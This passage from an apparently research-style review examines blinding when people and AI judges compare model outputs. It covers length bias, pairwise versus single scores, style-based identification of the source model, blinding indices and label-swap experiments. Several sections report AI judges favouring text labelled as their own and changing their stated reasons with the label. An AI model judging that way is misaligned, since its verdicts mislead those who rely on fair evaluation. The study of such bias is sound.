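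Pooling the lawyers' judgements on each task widened the gap. Yang and colleagues measured how well each method recovered the intended order with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. It averaged 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for rubrics. The correlation for comparisons can be this high, even though individual lawyers were right only two times in three, because each pair of quality levels got about 17 votes per task. If every vote has a 67% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time. Pooling helped the rubric scores much less because the two outputs got the same points in about three quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion.

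Length seriously complicates this result. The better output was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer document would have scored almost perfectly. Yang and colleagues therefore had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 pairs again. The researchers kept each excellent output and replaced the other output with a new version longer than the excellent one. The excellent output's win rate fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

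Yang and colleagues split the original 20.3-point advantage into a part that reverses with length and a part that doesn't. They attribute half the drop, 13.3 points, to length, which leaves 7.0 points for everything else. With equal lengths, the excellent output would win about 57% of the time. That isn't far above the rubrics' 54.2%, though the figures come from different sets of pairs and length may have helped the rubric scores too. The split also assumes that being longer helps as much as being shorter hurts. Some of the effect of length may be legitimate, since a longer memo can cover more of the exceptions a client needs to know.

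### The case for single scores: planted distractions

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested the opposite danger, that raters reward something irrelevant. Four open-weight language models from the Llama and Qwen families each judged pairs of responses from MT-Bench, a set of general questions. Another model then rewrote the losing response to sound more assertive, more elaborate or more flattering, with instructions to keep the facts unchanged, including any mistakes. The judge then evaluated the pair again.

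The rewriting reversed about 35% of the judges' preferences when they compared the two responses directly, and about 9% when they scored each response alone from 1 to 7. The three kinds of rewriting had almost the same effect. In a further test, making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive raised those models sharply in a ranking based on pairwise verdicts, but much less in one based on single scores.

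In another experiment, Tripathi and colleagues used formatting instructions that software could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs and including certain keywords, to create pairs of responses that followed the instructions equally well. When the judges compared the two responses directly, they called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, even though the prompt offered that option. When they scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score 85% to 93% of the time.

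Those identical scores were correct, but they also suggest that single scores resist distractions partly because they are insensitive. A judge that gave every response a 6 would also be unaffected by distractions. The judges' single scores in this experiment did usually rank a response that followed the instructions above one that broke them, even when the bad one sounded assertive. But breaking an instruction is a fairly obvious fault. The experiment doesn't show that single scores would pick up subtle differences between two good legal memos, and it included no human raters.

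### How both findings can hold

A rater's impressions of two answers might be worth 5.2 and 5.4 on a seven-point scale. If the rater scores them separately in whole points, both get a 5 and the difference disappears, whereas in a direct comparison the second answer wins. The direct comparison is more accurate if the extra 0.2 comes from better analysis, but the tie is more accurate if it comes from a confident tone.

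In *JudgmentBench*, the responses intended to be better were almost always longer, so a lawyer's preference for long documents counted as good judgement. When Yang and colleagues reversed the lengths, the lawyers' choices shifted too. Tripathi and colleagues always added the distraction to the response the judge had liked less, so any preference for the distraction counted as an error. Position can also shift choices. In *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), automated judges showed position bias mostly on close pairs.

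In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024) tested both formats on ordinary pairs from MT-Bench and on deceptive pairs, in which one response looked good but failed to follow the instructions. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each automated judge agreed with the human verdict.

| Judge | Ordinary pairs, scored singly | Ordinary pairs, compared | Deceptive pairs, scored singly | Deceptive pairs, compared |
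|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 | 61 | 52 | 36 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 67 | 78 | 68 |
| GPT-4 | 55 | 68 | 83 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 52 | 69 | 88 | 86 |

Every judge did better on ordinary pairs when it compared the two responses, and better on deceptive pairs when it scored each response separately. On deceptive pairs, comparing lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's result by 16 points but GPT-4o's by only 2, so the drop may be smaller still for current models.

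Jeong and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong pairwise verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the bad response and then chosen it anyway. They therefore had judges assess each response alone before comparing the two. This raised GPT-4o mini from 68% to 78% on the deceptive pairs but lowered it by 3 points on the ordinary ones. Human raters could work in the same order, though this experiment doesn't show whether it would help them.

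The better format therefore depends on what the organiser wants to know. Single scores suit requirements that a response either meets or doesn't, such as following instructions. Comparisons suit overall quality when the responses are close, if the organiser checks whether length or tone explains the result. A rubric also shows where a response lost points, which a preference alone doesn't.

### What each format does to blinding

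Putting two responses side by side makes their differences in style easier to see, which can help a rater guess the source. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people make such guesses, gives a rough estimate of this effect. If a rater can tell AI answers from human ones 69% of the time when seeing one answer, the same rater should be right 76% of the time when shown one of each, because the second answer provides another clue. The advantage is smaller when the rater doesn't know which kinds of source are in the pair, as in the physicians' survey, where any two of four systems could appear.

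The clinicians in *MedCaseAgent* had to say which report they preferred and guess which was AI-written. Researchers can use the answers to compare recognition with preference, but asking for a guess draws raters' attention to the source, so it is safer to ask after they have committed to a preference.

Scoring responses one at a time removes the side-by-side contrast, but raters can learn a model's habits if its responses come in blocks. Suppose a rater scores 20 responses from one model and then 20 from another. If a model names itself once, as Grok sometimes did in GDPval, the rater knows the source of the whole block. If the responses were shuffled, the rater could identify only that response and any others they can match to it by style. Blocks can also shift the rater's standards, since an average response looks better after ten poor ones.

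Raters can still learn to recognize models when responses are shuffled. This happens in pairwise comparisons too, because raters read two responses for every verdict. The physicians in Feng and colleagues' survey rated about eight pairs each, so they read about 16 answers from four systems. Limiting how many responses each rater sees from any one model helps in both formats.

If raters recognise a model, a slight bias towards it can matter more in a comparison than in a score. The bias may not change a rating on a seven-point scale, but it is enough to decide the winner between two nearly equal responses.

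## Whether raters can still tell which model wrote a response

Raters can favour a particular model only if they can tell which responses it wrote. Whether they can tell depends on the rater as well as the text. A classifier, which is software that sorts texts into categories, can be trained on thousands of labelled responses to detect differences in word frequency that no reader would notice. A general-purpose language model can guess without that training because its training data already included a lot of other models' writing. A physician who judges eight pairs of answers between appointments has neither advantage. So when a classifier identifies the source correctly, we know that the text contains clues, but not whether people notice them.

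### What a trained classifier can tell

Researchers have worked on identifying which model wrote a response since at least 2020. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to the main chatbots of the time (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3) and collected 11,000 responses from each. They trained a classifier on 10,000 responses per model and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

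Closely related models are harder to tell apart. Among four sizes of Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8%, where guessing would give 25%. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of Large Language Model Outputs*, Smith, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish twelve models and a group of human writers. Their best classifier reached 71%, where guessing would give about 8%, and it mostly confused similar models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A comparison of two versions of one model should therefore be easier to blind than a comparison of two rivals, but there are exceptions, such as the psychiatric interviews described earlier, where extra training made one version's interviews several times as long.

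Length and layout are the obvious clues, so Sun and colleagues tried to remove them by changing the prompt. The classifier could normally tell the four small open-weight models they used apart 96.3% of the time. Asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered its accuracy to 93.0%, and asking for plain text without lists or bold type lowered it to 91.4%.

They then altered the five chatbots' responses in various ways and trained a new classifier on each altered version. Each figure below therefore measures how much the altered text still revealed about which chatbot wrote it.

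| What the classifier saw | What was gone | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original responses | Nothing | 97.1 |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | Grammar, layout, order of points | 88.9 |
| Letters in random order | The words too | 39.1 |
| Layout marks only | All the wording | 73.1 |
| A paraphrase by another model | Much of the original wording | 91.4 |
| A Chinese translation | All the English wording | 91.8 |
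| A one-paragraph summary | Most of the detail and layout | 58.1 |

Shuffling the words barely lowered accuracy because each model has favourite words. ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "such as", while Claude preferred "based on" and used "the" and "and" less than the others. Shuffling the letters leaves only letter counts, which are almost the same for every model. The first word or piece of a word was enough for about 50% accuracy, so deleting stock openings removes a clue with little downside for the organiser.

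But the classifier did almost as well on Chinese translations, so it can't rely on word choice alone. Translation preserves the content of a response, including which points it makes, in how much detail and in what order. ChatGPT tended to add background, while Claude tended to keep to the essentials. Translation may also have preserved some of the layout and length, so the 91.8% accuracy can't be attributed to content alone. Summarising removes much more, yet accuracy was still nearly three times the chance level. Because the clues overlap, removing any one of them has little effect.

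### What a general-purpose model can tell

A classifier needs labelled examples from every model in the study. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five recent language models could name the model that wrote a text from that text alone, with no examples, web access or list of candidates. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 labs. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

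| Model making the guess | Lab, for texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI | Lab, for texts from the other eight labs | Model family, all texts | Exact model, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8 | 35.1 | 41.0 | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8 | 19.8 | 31.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5 | 12.0 | 27.9 | 7.1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8 | 0.2 | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 0.0 |

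The strongest guessers almost always identified the lab when it was one of the big three, but they rarely identified the exact model, such as Claude Opus 5.5, and usually named an older one from the same lab. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for 64% of texts from the three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026. Recognising the lab can still bias a comparison, because a rater who favours Anthropic doesn't need to know which version wrote the response.

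Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon wrongly attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues point to reports that several Chinese labs trained models on Claude's output, which could pass on its style. Sun and colleagues had seen the same mechanism on a small scale. After they trained two different models on the same ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy at telling them apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. If a rater gives higher scores to responses that read like Claude's, Kimi K3's responses may get higher scores too.

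Each guesser also had to list its clues. Some were about style, such as GPT's hedged claims, Claude's dry wit and Gemini's stacked adjectives. Others were punctuation habits, such as Claude's spaces around dashes in news articles and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks. Fable 5.2 identified one story as Gemini 3 Flash's partly from its mixed apostrophes. An organiser can standardise punctuation with a short script without changing the wording.

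Models vary widely in how well they can tell which model wrote a response. In *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?* (2026), Claude scored 70.4% at naming the source of political analyses without training for the task, on a measure that balances missed and false identifications, while Llama scored about 24%. Chance was 20%. Claude recognised 79.1% of its own texts but only 43.6% of Mistral's. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (2025) tested whether models could identify their conversation partner's family from a list of six, and found that within a family, models with stronger reasoning did better. Anyone using a frontier model as an automated judge should assume that it can recognise the leading labs' prose when asked, though it may not do so while scoring.

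Some comparisons include responses written by human professionals, who may also be identifiable. Fable 5.2 identified the writer of 55% of 15,136 anonymous, unpublished peer reviews. It was right for 76% of the reviewers it had rated as very familiar and none of those it had rated as unknown, so experts who have published a lot are at risk of being identified, while ordinary clinicians probably aren't. Short texts are also harder to attribute. Fable identified the writer of 14% of stories under 500 words and 43% of those over 4,000. If the same is true of AI writing, it should be harder to tell which models wrote two short lists of blood tests than which wrote two essays.

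### What people can tell

Very few researchers have tested whether people can name the model behind a response. The clearest figure comes from Sun's team, who were right only 60% to 70% of the time when they tried to tell two models apart themselves, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Study Shows Large Language Models Have Distinctive Styles*. Guessing would give 50%. Their classifier did far better, even when choosing among five models.

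This trial was informal, and the university doesn't give the number of texts or name the models, so the figure is only a rough guide. Still, the difference in accuracy between people and classifiers has a large effect on bias. If raters add half a point to their favourite model's score, the bias under the formula given earlier is 0.15 points when they guess right 65% of the time, and 0.47 points when they are as accurate as the classifier.

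Experienced users might do better than Sun's team. Someone who has used ChatGPT every day for two years has read thousands of labelled examples of its writing, much as a classifier does in training, and a rater who knows about GDPval's em dashes or Claude's first-person habit also has an advantage. But most raters aren't looking for clues, and their experience may be with an older version that wrote differently. SamuelGabriel's *Are LMARENA.ai Scores Skewed by Industry Insiders?* describes a game built to investigate whether insiders' votes distort a public ranking (see the section on voting sites). Giving such a game to the kinds of people who serve as raters would be an easy way to find out how well they do.

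In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer had frequent users sort 300 articles into human-written and AI-written, and the majority vote of five such users was wrong about only one. Studies like this are relevant to comparisons between a model and a person, but they provide little evidence about comparisons between two models, because a reader can be sure that a machine wrote both answers without knowing which model wrote which.

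### Asking raters to guess

An organiser can measure recognition by asking raters, after they have submitted their ratings, which model they think wrote each response. Clinical researchers have long asked patients and doctors to guess the treatment likewise. A standard measure, proposed in 2004 by the statistician Heejung Bang and colleagues, is the share of right guesses minus the share of wrong ones, with "don't know" answers included in the total.

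Suppose raters make 100 guesses about responses by model A. They get 55 right and 25 wrong, and answer "don't know" 20 times. Bang's index is 0.55 − 0.25 = 0.30. Random guessing would give 0, and 1 means every guess was right. An index of 0.30 could mean that raters recognised 30 of the responses and guessed at random on another 50, getting half of those right. With only 100 guesses, the figure is imprecise. If the guesses are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.13 to 0.47.

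Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list 0.2 and 0.3 as rules of thumb for the highest blinding index a well-blinded trial should have, though they advise against relying on a cut-off. In one trial they use as an example, cardiologists reviewed initial interpretations by either an AI system or a sonographer and had very little idea which was which. For the AI's work, they guessed right 557 times, guessed wrong 427 times and said "don't know" 756 times, which gives an index of 0.07. The index for the sonographers' work was 0.09.

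Bang's index can mislead when raters lean towards one answer. *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials* (Petroff, Bacak and colleagues, 2024) cites a trial of acupuncture against a sham version. Among patients who had real acupuncture, 33 guessed real and 11 guessed sham. Among those who had the sham, 36 guessed real and 9 guessed sham. The share who guessed real was similar in both groups, at 75% and 80%, so belief can't explain a difference in their outcomes. Yet Bang's index is 0.50 for the first group, which looks like a serious failure of blinding, and −0.60 for the second. Petroff and colleagues would instead compare the share who guess real in each group.

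Raters of AI responses could easily have this bias, since many people will guess ChatGPT when they have no idea. Similarly, in Desai and colleagues' test, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek named OpenAI or Anthropic as the source of most texts, regardless of who had written them.

The "don't know" option also causes problems. In one of Petroff and colleagues' trials, 29% of patients at one site chose it and 72% at another, probably because of how staff asked the question. Petroff and colleagues would drop the option and make everyone guess. *Is blinding in studies of manual soft tissue mobilisation of the back* reports a trial that calculated the index separately for each outcome assessor. The index was undefined for one assessor, who answered "don't know" every time. Another scored 0.27 for treated patients and −0.23 for controls, which suggests that this assessor tended to guess "treated" and couldn't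 really tell the groups apart. The index is worth calculating for each rater in a comparison of AI models too, because an average can hide one rater who recognises every model.

### More than two models

Bang's index assumes two groups. With four models, a rater who guesses at random is right 25% of the time and wrong 75%, so right minus wrong gives −0.50 when it should give zero. The correction for guessing used in multiple-choice exams solves this. With k models, divide the wrong guesses by k − 1 before subtracting them:

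index = (right − wrong / (k − 1)) / total

For two models, this is Bang's index. For four models, 55 right guesses, 25 wrong guesses and 20 "don't know" answers give (55 − 25/3) / 100, or about 0.47. The same number of right guesses is stronger evidence that raters can identify the models when there are more models to choose from, because each guess is less likely to be right by chance.

The analysis still has to account for any tendency to guess one model more often than the others. The grid below is an invented example with 100 guesses about each of three models.

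| True source | Guessed ChatGPT | Guessed Claude | Guessed Gemini | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70 | 20 | 10 | 0.55 |
| Claude | 60 | 30 | 10 | −0.05 |
| Gemini | 60 | 20 | 20 | −0.20 |

Raters guessed ChatGPT for 60 of every 100 responses by its rivals, so the top row alone makes them look better at recognising ChatGPT than they are. The average of the three indices, 0.10, is a fairer summary. It would be zero if all three rows were the same. An organiser should still publish the whole grid, because a low average can hide one model that raters recognise well among several that they confuse.

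Raters need the list of models to fill in such a grid, so they should see the list only after they finish rating. By then they will have forgotten many of the responses, so the organiser could show them a fresh set from the same models and ask about those.

### When a good guess isn't recognition

Suppose raters can't recognise any model's style but believe Claude is the best, so they name Claude as the author of whichever answer they preferred. If Claude wrote the preferred answer in 65 of 100 pairs, they will be right 65 times and wrong 35 times. Bang's index will still be 0.30, the same as in the earlier example.

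Medical trials have the same problem. Patients who get better tend to guess that they had the real treatment, and if the treatment works they will often be right. For this reason *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, like the 2010 edition, leaves tests of blinding off its checklist. It asks investigators who run one to report the findings completely, with their limitations. It also asks trials to report any known failure of blinding and the risk of it, which only 8% of 300 blinded trials in one sample did. It adds that checking for clues that could reveal the treatment can help if done before the trial starts. *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects* argues that leaving the test out lost researchers a chance to learn how expectations shape results, though it accepts that nobody knows whether a treatment's success causes unblinding or the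 reverse.

Petroff and colleagues recommend asking patients to guess their treatment soon after they receive it, before they can feel its effects. Raters of AI responses can't be asked that early, because they form a view of the quality while they read. But each rater judges many responses, whereas a patient usually has one treatment, so the organiser can also check the guesses for pairs in which the model expected to win lost. Raters who guess from quality will name the wrong model in those pairs, while raters who recognise the style will be right about as often as in the pairs it won. Ties also help, because a rater who saw no difference in quality can't have used it to guess.

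These checks aren't perfect. A rater may like a response because they recognise it, so their guess and preference will match even though recognition came first. Asking raters to explain their guesses helps a little, since "it always ends with a question" is a better sign of recognition than "it was the more thorough one". An organiser can also ask a separate panel from the same profession, who never rate anything, to make the guesses. That measures how identifiable the responses are to such people, but not what the actual raters were thinking.

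### Rewriting responses into a common style

Sun and colleagues' tests suggest that having another model rewrite every response in one neutral style does little to hide which model wrote it. Paraphrasing lowered the classifier's accuracy only from about 97% to 91%. The one-paragraph summary hid the source much better, but it also removed detail that raters would have been judging. A physician comparing two summaries, for example, can't tell which of the original answers listed the exceptions properly.

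Rewriting may hide a model's identity better from human raters than from Sun and colleagues' classifier, which they retrained on the paraphrases so it could learn each model's style after rewriting. Raters don't get that training. Desai and colleagues tested rewriting without retraining, which is more realistic, but only on human authors. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. On one set of private peer reviews, the share of writers that Opus 5.5 and Argon could name fell from about 41% to 15%. On stories, Argon's accuracy fell only from 18.6% to 15.8%. The content still helped identify the author, and it could also help identify a model that always covers certain points.

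Rewriting also has drawbacks. The rewriting model can introduce mistakes or correct existing ones, and it may change some models' responses more than others. If it comes from the same family as one of the competitors, it may leave that competitor's prose almost unchanged. Rewriting can also remove part of what the raters are supposed to judge, as with GDPval's files.

Light editing, such as standardising punctuation and deleting stock openings, is easier to justify than a full rewrite. A full rewrite is more useful as a check on part of the data, with one group of raters judging the original responses and another judging rewritten versions of them. If the ranking stays the same, it is unlikely to have come from raters recognising a model's style or preferring it. If the ranking changes, someone has to compare the rewrites with the originals to see whether the content changed too.

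## How knowing or guessing the source changes ratings

Recognising a model distorts a comparison only if it leads to identity bias, where the rater's belief about the source changes the rating. Ratings of named models alone don't measure this bias, because a famous model may score highly for its name or for the quality of its answers. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), for example, 24 students compared answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to questions about digital circuits. The students knew which model was which and chose the pairs themselves, because the researchers wanted to capture the influence of familiar brands. But no students compared the answers without names, so nobody can separate the brands' influence from the quality of the answers.

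Researchers isolate identity bias by keeping the text fixed and changing only the label. Some raters see no label, some see the true one and some see a false one. Researchers need the false label because a true one could help raters notice a real weakness, for instance by prompting them to check an AI answer for invented facts. If ratings change with the label even when it is false, the raters are responding to the label itself.

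### Human and AI labels

Haverals and Martin's experiment on literary passages used all three conditions. The 556 people and 13 AI models did the same task. In a second study, 14 AI models judged passages written by each of the 14. The table shows the percentage of choices that favored the AI passage over Queneau's.

| Raters | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
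| 556 people | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 | 13.7 |
| 13 AI models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 | 34.3 |
| 14 AI models (second study) | 54.5 | 39.9 | 65.7 | 25.8 |

The 13.7-point gap for people is the sum of two effects. Compared with blind rating, true labels lowered the AI passages' share by 7.5 points, and swapped labels raised it by 6.2. An ordinary unblinded study would show the true names, so 7.5 points is the better estimate of the effect that blinding prevents.

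Each of the 13 AI models shifted more than people did on average. The reasons the models gave for their choices also changed with the labels. Claude Sonnet 4 praised the invented alien words in Queneau's science-fiction passage under the true label, but dismissed the same words as excessive under the swapped one.

People may be swayed less by labels when a fault is easy to check. One exercise bans the letter "e", and GPT-4's version used it nine times. AI models chose that version 29% of the time when it was labeled correctly and 64% of the time when it was labeled as human-written. People chose it 39% of the time with the correct label and 18% with the human label, but only about 30 people judged it in each condition, so the drop could be due to chance.

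The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so some people may have deferred to a famous author rather than to human authors in general. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the plainer labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found similar shifts, but only with AI models as raters.

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues found that both people and automated judges rated information as more trustworthy when it was labelled human-written than when the same information was labelled AI-generated. Eye-tracking showed that people relied heavily on the label. In *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content*, Parshakov, Naidenova and colleagues (2025) report that people shown answers to popular questions preferred the AI-generated ones until they knew the source.

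All of these experiments compare human and AI sources, so they are most relevant to tests like GDPval, which compares models with professionals. When both responses come from AI models, a general dislike of AI affects both, so the concern is whether raters prefer one company's name to another's.

### Names of AI models

Most experiments that swap AI names have used automated judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude each wrote a blog post on ten topics and then voted for the best post on each. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% with true labels, and 18.5% when they carried Gemini's name. Across all the judges, votes moved by up to 50 percentage points, but scores for qualities such as coherence moved by no more than 12. Close quality between the posts would explain this difference,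 because a small change in a score could change which post came first. The exact percentages are imprecise because the experiment covered only ten topics.

A label can shift scores without naming a brand. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten language models judge sets of 20 story ingredients, which models had picked from a shared list of 200. The sets contained no model-written prose, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. On a seven-point scale, a set scored about 4.9 on average when it was labelled "your own selection" in the prompt and about 4.5 when it was attributed to "another language model". Which model had actually picked the set made almost no difference.

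Ansari and colleagues found that revealing names slightly weakened judges' preference for their own answers. This can be consistent with the results above, because their measure compares a judge's ranking of its own answer with the other judges' rankings of the same answer. If showing Claude's name moved Claude's answer up one place in every judge's ranking, including Claude's own, the measure wouldn't change. Names could therefore have had a large effect on the rankings without affecting self-preference much.

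Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, tested whether a file name alone changes ratings. Three AI models scored the writing in four of Popov's own documents, including an overview of junior chess in Wales and a sample exam answer. Only the file name changed, attributing the text to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, "Sergey", "Chen" or nobody. Each model scored each version 152 times on a scale from 0 to 10. The table shows how many points the names added or removed, on average and for the documents with the lowest and highest effects.

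| Judge | AI name instead of "Sergey" or no name: average | Range over four documents | Own family's name instead of a rival's: average | Range over four documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.09 | −0.23 to −0.02 | −0.04 | −0.14 to +0.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.12 | −0.15 to +0.23 | −0.10 | −0.56 to +0.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | −0.20 | −0.35 to −0.07 | +0.05 | +0.03 to +0.07 |

The average effects are small, but for Claude they combine large effects in opposite directions. Naming Claude's own model family as the source lowered its score for the chapter from a planned book by 0.56 points and raised its score for the exam answer by 0.75. For comparison, Claude's average scores for its highest- and lowest-rated documents were 1.9 points apart.

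The effect of a name also depends on how the judge receives it. In the main experiment, the file name was part of the prompt, and adding Claude's name raised the score Claude gave the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When Popov uploaded the file instead, the same name lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. An effect measured in one set-up may therefore not hold in another, even with the same judge and text.

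Researchers have tested this much less with human raters. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) had 403 American adults debate GPT-4o, introduced as either the American chatbot "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese chatbot "ZhengheAI". People began with less trust in the supposedly Chinese model's intentions, but it changed their opinions about as much as the American one did. This shows that people can distrust a source without discounting its arguments, but it is only indirect evidence about ratings, because being persuaded by an answer isn't the same as rating it highly.

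### Expectations about a model

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) misled some participants about which version of a model they were using. Each of the 162 participants read a page with a model's name, release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity, then worked with one of three versions of GPT or Claude, which didn't always match the page. The researchers called a model "oversold" if, for example, someone using GPT-3.5 had read that it was GPT-5, and "undersold" if someone using GPT-5 had read that it was GPT-3.5. The tasks were to recreate a target image, draft a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms.

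Before starting work, the oversold group rated their model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 and the undersold group at 4.79. For usefulness and ease of use, the averages were 4.21 and 3.96 out of 5. After the tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

GPT-5 scored the finished work against a rubric, and its scores depended more on the real model than on the description. Each step up in the real version raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations. Each step up in the description, from undersold to accurate to oversold, raised it by 0.14 standard deviations, which is not clearly different from zero.

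The description therefore changed what people thought of the model, with no clear effect on what they made with it. It could still have affected the work, since the effect, judging by its p-value, could lie anywhere between about −0.11 and 0.39. The scoring was also noisy, as GPT-5's scores had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better.

Morabito and colleagues conclude that evaluations by users need either blinding or a measure of what users expected. In their experiment, unlike in a comparison of finished responses, the description affected how people used the model, so the responses didn't stay fixed. For example, the oversold group sent more and shorter messages on the acronyms. The page's capability scores were also a stronger hint than a name alone.

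People raised their ratings when the model exceeded their expectations and lowered them when it fell short. The quality of the finished work predicted neither change. A good reputation can therefore raise a model's early ratings but lower later ones by setting high expectations.

### Unblinded assessors in medical trials

Medical researchers have studied this problem for much longer, and their reviews disagree about how much blinding matters. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 47 studies. The closest match to a label swap comes from 83 trials in which blinded and unblinded assessors judged the same outcomes. The unblinded assessors' odds ratios were 0.86 times the blinded assessors', so if blinded assessors found that a treatment cut the odds of a bad outcome by 30%, unblinded assessors would find a cut of about 40%. Comparisons between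 different trials gave a similar figure of 0.82, but the one study that adjusted for other differences between trials found no clear effect (1.04). *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020) also found no average difference. It concluded that blinding may matter less than people believe, or that such studies may be too imprecise or confounded to detect its effect. The kind of outcome may explain some of the disagreement. In *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, the ratio was 1.01 when objective and subjective outcomes were pooled, but 0.64 for subjective yes-or-no outcomes. Even for subjective outcomes, *Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* found that the direction and size of the bias were unpredictable.

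### A simple estimate of the bias

An organiser can estimate how much recognition could distort a result by multiplying two numbers:

bias = share of comparisons in which raters recognise the source × shift in the win rate when they do

If raters recognise the source in 40% of comparisons, and this raises their favourite's win rate by 15 points in those comparisons, its overall win rate rises by 0.40 × 15 = 6 points. Two equally good models would then split their decided comparisons 56 to 44. The gap between their win rates would be 12 points instead of zero, because each vote that changes sides adds a win for one model and removes one from the other.

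Collecting more votes reduces the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, but leaves the bias as it was.

| Decided pairs | Standard error (points) | Expected 95% interval for the win rate | Bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2.5 | 51% to 61% | 6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 55% to 57% | 6 |

The true win rate is 50% in both rows. The larger study is just more confident about the wrong answer.

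The share recognised is smaller than the share of correct guesses, because some guesses are right by luck. With two names to choose from, 70% correct corresponds to about 40% recognised, so the estimate matches the earlier formula, (2a − 1) × b, with b measured in points of win rate. Sun's team told two models apart with 60% to 70% accuracy, which corresponds to recognising 20% to 40%. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), participants rated all the responses, then looked through them again and marked those they believed were AI-generated.

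The shift is harder to measure. The 7.5-point shift from Haverals and Martin would give a bias of 3 points at 40% recognition, but it comes from human and AI labels on literary passages. An organiser could measure the shift by showing true names to one random group of raters and swapped names to another. Half the difference between the two groups' win rates estimates the shift, with a standard error of about 1.8 points if each group decides 400 pairs. This may overstate the effect of recognition, since raters who see a name have less doubt about the source than raters who guess it from style.

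The estimate also assumes that wrong guesses help each model equally often. They won't if one model resembles a favourite that isn't in the study. If raters like Claude and mistake Kimi K3 for it in 30% of comparisons with a third model, the same 15-point shift would give Kimi K3 a 4.5-point gain, even though nobody recognised it.

Multiplying the average recognition rate by the average rating shift can underestimate bias if the raters who recognise models most often are also the most biased. Suppose half the raters are heavy users who recognise the source 70% of the time and shift their ratings by 25 points when they do, while the other half recognise it 10% of the time and shift by 5. The averages are 40% and 15 points, which multiply to 6 points, but the actual bias is (0.70 × 25 + 0.10 × 5) / 2 = 9 points. If the heavy users shift by 5 points and the others by 25, the averages are the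 same but the bias is only 3 points.

### Does possible recognition invalidate a result?

A result is invalid on the grounds of recognition only if raters did recognise the models, this shifted their ratings, and the shifts favoured one side overall.

Raters may not notice clues to a response's source, so evidence that they recognized the source has to come from asking them, or similar people, to guess it.

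The label experiments make it plausible that recognising a response's source shifts subjective judgements, but most of the evidence about AI brand names comes from automated judges. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, labels shifted AI models' judgements about two and a half times as much as people's. Using an automated judge's figure to estimate the bias of a panel of physicians could therefore greatly exaggerate it.

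Raters' preferences can also partly cancel out. If 60% of raters favour model A by 15 points, 40% favour model B by 15, and both groups recognise the source 40% of the time, the net bias is 1.2 points, compared with 6 if every rater favoured A. Cancelling is less likely when raters share a favourite, so it matters that about half of the physicians in Feng and colleagues' survey had OpenEvidence accounts. Bias can also work against the winner. If GDPval's graders spotted AI work and were biased towards human work, the published results understate the models' performance.

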